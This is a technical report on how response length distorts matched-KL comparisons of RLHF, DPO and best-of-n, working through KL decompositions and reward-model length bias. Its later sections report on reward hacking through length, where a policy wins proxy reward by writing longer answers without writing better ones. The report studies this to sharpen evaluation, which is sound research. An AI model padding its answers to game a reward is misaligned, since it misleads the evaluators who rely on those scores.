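# Response length as a confound when alignment methods are compared by KL divergence

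## KL divergence as a measure of how far training moves a model

In information theory, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Alignment researchers train language models to give more helpful or safer answers, and they use KL divergence to measure how far this training has moved a model from its starting point. They also use it to compare training methods. If two methods move the model equally far, the one that produces better answers is considered better. This comparison is fair only if a given amount of KL divergence means the same thing for both methods, which may not be true when their answers differ in length.

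### Policies and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one of them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the product is $\pi(y \mid x)$. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In most chat settings the response ends when the sampler draws a special end-of-sequence token, so the policy also determines how likely each response length is.

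The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before alignment training. It has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. It stays frozen while the policy changes.

Alignment training also needs a measure of response quality. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggle to score single responses consistently, so they asked their labellers to pick the best of several. Researchers fit a reward model to such choices. It is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the logistic function of $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is two points higher has an 88%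 chance. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

A learned reward model makes mistakes, so the literature distinguishes between two rewards. The proxy reward is the score from the learned model that training optimizes. The gold reward is the score or judgement that stands for true quality in an experiment. Human judgement is expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Using a model as the gold reward lets researchers score every answer with both rewards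 and see where the scores diverge.

### RLHF, best-of-n and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps in the version of Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*: collect human comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to them, then train the policy against that reward model. In the last step the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy. The objective is

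$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of each unit of KL. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores are worth something.

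Best-of-n does not train the policy. For every prompt, it draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores them with the proxy reward and returns the one with the highest score. The distribution of the returned response is still a policy, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses it as one. So it makes sense to ask how far best-of-n has moved from the reference model.

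Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

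Solving for the reward splits it into two parts. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under $\pi^*$ and its probability under the reference model, and the other is $\beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but the difference. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ this leaves the loss

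$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Training on it raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, always measured against the reference model. Whether the result is the policy that RLHF would have reached is less settled than the derivation suggests: *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the equivalence as resting on an implicit assumption.

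### KL divergence over whole responses

For a single prompt, the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible response and weights each log-ratio by how often the policy produces that response. Researchers then average over prompts. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Because $y$ is a whole response, this is the sequence-level KL. Rafailov and colleagues note that it equals the sum of the divergences at each token.

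Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the first answer 0.9 and the second 0.1. The log-ratio is $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$ for the first answer and $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.609$ for the second. Weighting these by the policy's probabilities gives a KL of $0.9 \times 0.588 - 0.1 \times 1.609 = 0.368$ nats. A policy that always gave the first answer would have a KL of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, the maximum in this example. If training had changed nothing, the KL would be zero.

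KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If we had weighted by the reference model's probabilities and inverted the ratio, the result for the same two models would have been 0.511 nats. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "KL distance", though common in conversation, is a loose term, partly because of this asymmetry. The RLHF penalty uses the version with samples from the policy, which grows large when the policy often produces responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability.

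Real models have too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy. For each response, they add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the policy and under the reference model, then subtract the reference total from the policy total. They average these differences over the samples.

### Why KL goes on the horizontal axis

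Reward alone is a poor basis for comparing methods, because lowering $\beta$ can increase reward by letting the policy drift further from the reference model. The RLHF objective already penalizes KL, so it is natural to report KL alongside reward. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. They used a controller that raised $\beta$ when the measured KL exceeded a target and lowered it when the KL fell short, changing $\beta$ by at most 2% per step.

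KL can also be computed for almost any method, because each one yields a distribution over responses that can be compared with the reference model's. Other measures are less general, such as the number of training steps, which doesn't apply to best-of-n, or $n$, which doesn't apply to DPO. Gao and colleagues computed the KL of best-of-n from $n$ alone. KL can be measured even for methods trained without a KL penalty. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that some recent methods have dropped the penalty, including some for tasks with checkable answers. Lambert still describes it as the most popular form of regularization, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

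Then there is a more ambitious reading, in which KL is the amount of optimization that a method has applied. Aouad and colleagues call it "optimization effort" and set a KL budget, a cap of $K$ nats on what the policy may use. They have a theorem to back the usage. In their model every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference model chooses among answers without regard to reward. A standard inequality states that, for any function $f$ of the outcome, the average of $f$ under the policy is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the reference. Take $f$ to be $t$ times the amount by which the reward exceeds its mean. The last term is then at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

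$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. So a model that moves 2 nats can gain at most two standard deviations of reward, and one that moves 8 nats at most four, whatever the method. This square root is also why many published plots use a square-root scale for the KL axis.

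The theorem gives only an upper bound, though. A policy can increase its KL through changes unrelated to reward, such as a change of tone, and gain no reward from them. For this reason, Gao and colleagues advised in 2022 against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. They did view KL as a resource that a method uses up, and within one method they found clean trends, with gold reward first rising with KL and later falling. Much of the later literature cites their curves but still uses KL to compare algorithms.

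One defence of the practice does not depend on the optimization reading. KL may track how much of the reference model's general ability survives training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains its role this way. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which forgetting of earlier tasks correlated strongly with KL ($R^2 = 0.96$). This is reasonably good support, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL in the opposite direction, weighting by the original model's probabilities.

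### Reading a reward-against-KL curve

To draw the curve, one runs a method several times with different values of $\beta$, or saves checkpoints during a single training run, and measures the mean reward and mean KL of each resulting policy. For best-of-n, one varies $n$ instead. Each policy is a point, with KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The upper edge of the points is the method's frontier, the highest reward it has reached at each KL.

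A matched-KL comparison shows which method's frontier is higher at a given KL value. If one method's frontier is higher at every value, researchers usually consider that method better, regardless of the KL budget. If the frontiers cross, the verdict depends on the budget.

The best-known example is the sentiment experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, in which models were trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They did 22 training runs, with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO and four values of $\beta$ for DPO. They evaluated the policies every 100 steps and plotted reward against sequence-level KL. DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward, and they concluded that DPO "strictly dominates" PPO in the trade-off between reward and KL.

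Many papers have since relied on the same reasoning. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) states it most plainly, crediting its method with higher reward "for equivalent movements away from the reference policy". *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of plot to conclude that its algorithm and PPO perform alike, because their curves nearly overlap. He et al. show that a modified PPO has a frontier above that of standard PPO, and that the gap widens as KL grows. They also check this result with win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Against the starting model, their variant without clipping won 88% of the time and standard PPO won 81%.

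Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the highest reward that any method could reach at each KL, using only samples from the reference model. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to that limit at every KL. PPO and the related method GRPO (group relative policy optimization) stayed well below it, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret as a structural weakness of current reinforcement learning methods.

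When reward is plotted against KL, the choice between proxy and gold reward can change which method looks better. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to their reinforcement learning runs raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so the penalized runs would have looked like a better method on a plot of proxy reward.

### Two answers at 15 nats

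The horizontal axis, KL divergence, gets less scrutiny. Ziegler and colleagues produced one of the earliest plots of this kind in a 2019 experiment. Every continuation in that experiment was exactly 24 tokens long, so policies with the same KL also produced text of the same length. In most later work, response length can vary, and training often changes it. Stiennon and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their trained models wrote longer summaries, and they called length a confounding factor in judgements of quality.

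As an illustration, two methods might start from the same reference model and both end at a KL divergence of 15 nats from it. The first produces answers of 150 tokens and the second produces answers of 300. If the second has the higher reward, it sits directly above the first on a plot of reward against KL divergence and is judged better.

The two policies have the same average log-ratio per response, 15 nats, so a typical response is about $e^{15}$, or 3.3 million, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. But the 15 nats are a total over tokens. The average per token is 0.1 nats for the first method and 0.05 for the second, so the first policy departs twice as much from the reference model at each step, on average. Whether the two methods have moved the model equally far therefore depends on whether divergence is measured per response or per token.

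## How sequence-level KL adds up over a response

Both policies in the last example have a KL divergence of 15 nats from the reference model, although one writes twice as much as the other. How much length contributed to each total depends on where in the response the divergence arises. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total exactly into one term for each position.

### The chain rule when length is random

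Let $T$ be the number of tokens in a response, counting the end-of-sequence token as the last one. $T$ varies from one sample to the next. Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio of a whole response is a sum:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the part of the response before position $t$. The final term compares the two models' probabilities of stopping where the response stopped.

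Sequence-level KL is the average of this sum over responses from the policy. Take one position and hold its prefix fixed. The policy draws the next token from its own distribution, so the average of the $t$-th term over that draw is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after that prefix. Call this number $k_t(y_{<t})$. It is never negative, though single log-ratios often are. Putting these averages in place of the log-ratios gives

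$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t(y_{<t})\right],$$

which is the form that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use for responses of random length.

The random upper limit $T$ needs some care because it depends on the tokens the policy draws. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, extend every response to infinite length by having both models repeat the end-of-sequence token with probability 1 once it has appeared. The models' next-token distributions are then identical, so every later position adds zero. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) uses essentially the same method for experiments that stop at a time that depends on the data, with zeros in place of the observations that never happened. After this padding,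 the limit is no longer random and the ordinary chain rule applies.

It also becomes clear that only responses still running at position $t$ contribute there. The sum can therefore run over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P(T \ge t)\;\bar{k}_t,$$

where $P(T \ge t)$ is the share of the policy's responses that reach position $t$, and $\bar{k}_t$ is the mean next-token KL among those responses. Amini and colleagues give an equivalent version, a sum over all possible prefixes of the prefix's probability times the next-token KL after it, and *The Role of $n$-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) contains the proof. Grouping the prefixes by length turns one version into the other.

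Suppose half of a policy's responses have 100 tokens and half have 300, and the mean next-token KL is 0.05 nats at every position. All responses reach the first 100 positions, which contribute $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ nats. Only half reach the next 200, which contribute $200 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 5$ nats, so the total is 10 nats.

Both the lengths and the prefixes in this formula come from the policy. The reference model's typical response length is not in the formula, and matters only through the probability that the reference model gives to the end-of-sequence token after each of the policy's prefixes. A cap on response length also ends responses, but it adds nothing to the KL because the same cap cuts off both models with certainty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a cap of 1,024 tokens in training.

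A token affects the sum through its own term, $k_t$, and through later terms, because it changes the prefixes they depend on. Stopping sets all later terms to zero. Tang and Munos found that several widely used training programs differentiate each token's KL separately, so the gradient omits the token's effect on later terms, including the incentive to stop before more KL accumulates. Shah and colleagues note that PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO popularized adding it to the loss, which leaves out this effect. Two runs with the same $\beta$ may therefore penalize a longer answer differently. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the full gradient reduced sequence-level KL faster than the token-by-token versions did.

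### When KL is proportional to length

If $\bar{k}_t$ has the same value $\kappa$ at every position, it comes out of the sum. What remains, $\sum_t P(T \ge t)$, is the mean length, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[T].$$

For example, a policy that diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.05 nats per token has a sequence-level KL of 10 nats if its responses average 200 tokens, and 15 nats if they average 300. The KL is 50% higher in the second case even though the per-token divergence is the same.

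Statisticians know this identity from sequential testing. *CITE* (2026), which concerns inference from repeated samples of a language model's answers, proves for independent draws that the KL at the moment of stopping equals the expected number of draws times the KL of one draw. In a sequential test, the same stopping rule applies under both distributions, so the decision to stop cancels out of the likelihood ratio. A language model instead stops by sampling a token, to which the policy and the reference model may give different probabilities, so the decision to stop can also add to the KL.

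The identity also extends to steps of several kinds. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) covers bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes an outcome. To get the total KL, one multiplies the expected number of times the learner picks each option by the KL of one observation from it, then adds up the results. The same sum works for text if one groups positions by the size of their next-token KL. For example, if a 200-token answer has 10 tokens that are real choices, at 0.8 nats each, and 190 that are routine, at 0.01 nats each, the total is $8 + 1.9 = 9.9$ nats. A hundred more routine tokens would add 1 nat, but if five of those hundred were real choices, the hundred would add 4.95 nats.

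For any pair of models, sequence-level KL equals mean length times mean per-token KL, if the per-token mean is defined as total KL divided by mean length. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) use this definition in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, counting the end-of-sequence token in the length. (Other ways of averaging give other numbers, as a later section explains.) The equation is true by definition, but it predicts the effect of longer answers only if the per-token rate stays the same when length changes, so how fast KL increases has to be measured. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) says only that KL "generally increases with the number of tokens", and for that reason divides by text length when comparing models.

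### Where in the response the drift occurs

The available measurements mostly contradict the idea that KL accumulates at a constant rate over a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reported that the KL between aligned models and their unaligned counterparts was largely concentrated in the first few tokens, where a model either begins a refusal or doesn't. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model trained with DPO, with next-token KL against the reference model starting high and falling considerably as the response went on.

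This makes sense because the chain rule conditions each token's KL term on the prefix. The term at position 100 compares the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions after the policy's first 99 tokens. If those tokens are part of a numbered list, a capable reference model will usually continue the list too. Opening with a list may have added several nats, but later tokens that follow naturally from that opening add very little.

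*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, provides the most detailed measurements. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used responses from the trained models to competition mathematics problems, 32 per problem, and compared the base and trained models' next-token distributions at every position. Divergence was almost zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at over 98% for one trained with SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. Average divergence was highest near the start, fell through the middle and rose modestly towards the end, where the team links it to answer formatting and the decision to stop. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model instead raised divergence across the whole response.

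These percentages are shares of positions and don't translate directly into shares of nats. The team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. KL has no such ceiling, so a few positions could account for even more of the total than the plots suggest. The team also plotted divergence against relative position, the token's index divided by the response length. This makes it easy to see that beginnings and endings differ from the middle, but it doesn't show whether the hundred extra tokens of a longer answer diverge as much as the tokens before them.

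The pattern does not always hold. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to think through safety questions, reports next-token KL that stays high across positions on safety prompts but is very low on general ones. The same model can therefore be close to the constant-rate case on one set of prompts and hardly drift on another, so a KL averaged over mixed prompts depends on the mix.

Suppose a policy drifts by 0.5 nats at each of the first 20 tokens and by 0.005 nats at each later one. If every response is exactly 200 tokens long, its KL is 10.9 nats, about the same as under the constant rate of 0.05. Lengthening the responses to 300 tokens raises its KL only to 11.4 nats, while the constant-rate policy would reach 15. Working out how much length contributed to a reported KL therefore requires both $\bar{k}_t$ at each position and the share of responses that reach that position.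 A plot of $\bar{k}_t$ alone gives position 500 the same visual weight whether all responses reach it or only one in fifty does.

### Separating length from content

The chain rule spreads the cost of a change in length over many positions, which makes it hard to see what the change itself cost. A second decomposition isolates it. The length of a response is a function of the response, so the policy's probability for $y$ factors into the probability of its length and the probability of $y$ among responses of that length:

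$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(T \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, T).$$

The reference model's probability factors in the same way. Taking the log of the ratio and averaging over the policy's responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(T \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(T \mid x)\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{T \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x, T)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, T)\big)\Big]}_{\text{content at equal length}}.$$

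The first term is the KL between the policy's and the reference model's distributions of response length. The second is the KL between their distributions of responses at a given length, averaged over lengths according to how often the policy produces each one.

Neither term can be negative, so whatever the training method, the sequence-level KL is at least the length term, which is the KL between the policy's and the reference model's length distributions. The two are equal when the second term is zero, which happens when the policy differs from the reference model only in how often each length occurs. In that case, its 300-token responses have the same distribution as the reference model's 300-token responses, and likewise at every other length.

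It is tempting to equate the length term with the cost of the end-of-sequence decisions in the chain rule, but they can differ. At each position the next-token KL does split into a part for the decision to stop or continue and a part for the choice of token if the response continues:

$$k_t = \mathrm{KL}(\text{stop or continue}) + P(\text{continue})\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{next token, given that it continues}),$$

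with both probabilities taken after the prefix $y_{<t}$ and $P(\text{continue})$ taken from the policy. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) has a similar split for an agent that acts until it reaches a goal, with one KL term for stopping and another for the action at each step, both weighted by the chance that the process is still running. There the stopping time has a distribution of its own, separate from the agent's actions, and the weighted stopping terms add up to the KL between the length distributions. A language model's stopping probability depends on what it has written, so the equality breaks down.

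For example, suppose the reference model opens its answer in one of two ways, each half the time. One opening leads to a direct reply of 50 tokens and the other to a walkthrough of 250. After training, the policy chooses the walkthrough 90% of the time and is otherwise unchanged. Mean length rises from 150 to 230 tokens. The KL is 0.368 nats, the same as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and all of it comes from the opening token. The probability of stopping at each point, given the preceding text, is unchanged, so logging the KL of the end-of-sequence token would miss the shift in length completely. But the KL between the length distributions is also 0.368 nats, so the second decomposition attributes the entire change to length.

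### The cost of lengthening when lengths are geometric

To put a number on the minimum, one needs a distribution of lengths, and the simplest is the geometric. Suppose the reference model stops with the same probability $p$ at every position, whatever it has written. Its mean length is then $1/p$. The policy stops with a lower probability $q$ and otherwise behaves identically. For a response of length $T$, the log-ratio is $\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ for each of the $T-1$ tokens at which it continues, and $\ln\frac{q}{p}$ for the token at which it stops. The policy's mean length is $1/q$, so the average is

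$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{q}{p} + \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Let $r = p/q$ be the factor by which the mean length has grown. When responses are more than a few dozen tokens long, the second term is close to $r - 1$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx r - 1 - \ln r.$$

Raising the mean length by half ($r = 1.5$) takes $\ln(2/3) + 1.5 - 1$, or about 0.09 nats of KL. Doubling it takes $\ln(1/2) + 2 - 1$, or about 0.31 nats. The starting length hardly changes these values. The exact formula gives 0.095 nats for an increase from 200 tokens to 300, and 0.308 nats for an increase from 200 to 400.

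The two parts of the sum have opposite signs. When length increases from 200 tokens to 300, each token at which the response continues is slightly more probable under the policy, and together these tokens contribute about +0.50 nats. The end-of-sequence token is less probable under the policy and contributes −0.41. A program that sums the log-ratios of sampled tokens but omits the end-of-sequence token would therefore give 0.50 nats instead of the true 0.095, so it is worth checking whether a published KL includes that token.

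No other policy could do it for less, if the reference model's lengths are geometric. The inequality behind the square-root bound in the previous section applies here with $f = \theta T$, for a small positive number $\theta$. If the reference model's mean length is $m$, the average of $e^{\theta T}$ under it is close to $1/(1-\theta m)$. The policy's mean length is $rm$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \ge \theta r m + \ln(1 - \theta m).$$

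The right side is largest when $\theta m = 1 - 1/r$, where it again equals $r - 1 - \ln r$. Changing the stopping probability by the same amount at every position therefore raises the mean length with the smallest possible KL divergence.

Real response lengths don't follow a geometric distribution, and lengthening real responses probably takes more KL than the geometric model predicts. A geometric distribution is very spread out, with a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so a model with a mean of 200 tokens would often produce 400 or more without any training. Suppose instead that an answer has four successive parts, each of geometric length. The standard deviation is then half the mean, and the KL from lengthening each part adds up, so raising the mean by half takes 0.38 nats and doubling it takes 1.2. With sixteen parts, the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean and the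 figures become 1.5 and 4.9 nats. If the reference model always wrote exactly 200 tokens, any model that sometimes wrote more would have infinite KL from it. Researchers compute KL for each prompt and then average, so what matters is how much length varies among answers to the same prompt. A dataset that mixes one-line questions with requests for essays can have a wide overall spread of lengths even if the length for each prompt varies little.

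Lengthening responses by holding back the end-of-sequence token after an answer is complete adds a lot of KL. After a closing sentence, the reference model may give that token a probability of 0.99. A policy that stops there only half the time adds 1.6 nats at that one position, about five times the KL from doubling the mean of a geometric length distribution. A policy can write more with much less KL by favouring, from the outset, the kinds of answer that the reference model would have made long, as in the example of the two openings.

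So the 0.09 and 0.31 nats are at the low end of what to expect, but they show how little KL a change in length can add. Amini and colleagues estimated a KL of 6.76 nats between a small model tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews and its reference model. Doubling the mean of a geometric length distribution would add less than 5% of that.

### Two opposite errors

The table gives the KL of three invented policies at three lengths. In the first two rows, every response has the stated length. In the third, response lengths follow a geometric distribution, the stated length is the policy's mean, and the reference model's mean is 200 tokens.

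| How the policy differs from the reference model | 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats at every token | 10.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 nats at each of the first 20 tokens, 0.005 afterwards | 10.9 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Only the probability of stopping | 0 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

Sequence-level KL grows with response length even when the change per token stays the same. Suppose two methods both shift the wording of every token by 0.05 nats, but the second also halves the probability of stopping, so its answers average 400 tokens instead of 200. The first method's KL is 10 nats and the second's is about 20.3. Only 0.3 nats of the difference come from the change in stopping probability, and the other 10 come from 200 more tokens of the same altered wording. On a plot of reward against KL, the second method looks inefficient, as though it had changed the model twice as much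 at each token. To reach 10 nats with 400-token answers, it would have to cut its drift per token by more than half. The 20.3 nats correctly measure how far the tuned model's distribution over whole responses is from the reference model's, but they shouldn't be read as a sign that the method alters the model more at each token.

When drift is confined to the opening, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose two methods both accumulate 10 nats of KL in how an answer begins and follow the reference model closely after that, but the second again halves the probability of stopping. Its total KL is then about 10.3 nats. On the square-root scale that many papers use for the KL axis, the two points are 1.5% apart, and most readers would call that a matched-KL comparison. If the longer answers score higher, the whole gain looks like an improvement in method at equal KL, even though the methods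 differ only in that the second writes twice as much.

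## How reward models that favour length raise scores and KL together

The last example assumed that longer answers score higher, which is usually true of learned reward models. Training against these models also tends to make answers longer. Since sequence-level KL grows with length too, longer answers alone can raise both reward and KL on a reward-against-KL plot.

### From preference data to longer answers

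The bias toward length starts in the comparisons that train the reward model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a public collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists earlier studies that found the same tendency in other collections.

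A 58% majority is modest, but the Bradley–Terry loss turns any such regularity into reward. Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two answers is longer. It minimizes its loss by giving the longer answer $\ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32$ more points, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 58% chance of preference at that difference. A real reward model also uses the content, but using length still lowers the loss on pairs whose content gives it no clear signal.

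When the policy is trained against this reward with $\beta = 0.04$, a gain of 0.32 points offsets the penalty on up to $0.32/0.04 = 8$ nats of KL. In the invented examples of the previous section, raising the mean length by half required between 0.1 and 1.5 nats. So even a reward model that measures quality very poorly can reward longer answers by more than their KL penalty.

The policy's KL then rises further, because longer answers have more tokens to sum over and because training also changes the wording, which can increase the divergence at each token.

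### When the longer answer is better

Length and preference can be correlated for several reasons. Annotators may want relevant detail, which takes words, so a policy that learns to add detail produces answers that are both longer and better. Careful writers may get their facts right and also happen to write more, in which case length predicts quality in the data but lengthening an answer doesn't improve it. Annotators may also simply like long answers. The reward model is trained only on the comparisons, which look the same in all of these cases. When a policy gains proxy reward by writing more without a matching gain in quality, researchers call it length bias or reward hacking. This report uses the narrower term "length exploitation".

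Separating these cases requires changing an answer's length without changing its content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) did this in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* by having GPT-4o-mini add or remove filler, redundant sentences and wordy phrasing. They then used a classifier to check that the meaning was unchanged. They counted a pair of answers as length-biased if more than half of these rewrites reversed a 3-billion-parameter reward model's ranking of the two, and 47% of 49,861 pairs met this criterion.

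Kim and colleagues had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the figure does not describe preference data in general. Rewriting an answer also changes its wording, which can change the score by itself, so some of the reversals probably had little to do with length. Even so, reversals in nearly half of the pairs are hard to explain if the reward model was responding mainly to content.

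There is also evidence that rewarding length is sometimes justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2025 work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Zhao and colleagues concede that the true correlation between preference and length may not be zero, since users often want a thorough explanation and sometimes ask for one.

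For tasks with checkable answers, the reward can be correctness. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO then pushes towards longer responses only when the correct responses in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. Length alone does not raise the reward in that setting, but the extra tokens still add to the KL. Useful lengthening therefore moves a method along the plot's horizontal axis, just as padding does.

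### PPO in three settings

The most detailed study of length in RLHF dates from 2023. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets:

- WebGPT, with human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack, with technical questions from StackExchange, where upvotes decide which answer counts as preferred.
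- RLCD, with dialogues in which a model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different instructions, such as an instruction to be unhelpful.

The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04. AlpacaFarm, which uses OpenAI models to choose between two answers, provided the win rates on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The table gives the main results.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
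| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with $\beta = 0.12$ | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

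WebGPT has the mildest length imbalance in its data but the strongest correlation with length in its reward model, so the reward model did not just copy the imbalance. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on every training pair over several passes through the data. It stayed close to zero on most pairs. The model became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human labels only 61.5% of the time and had apparently learned little besides length.

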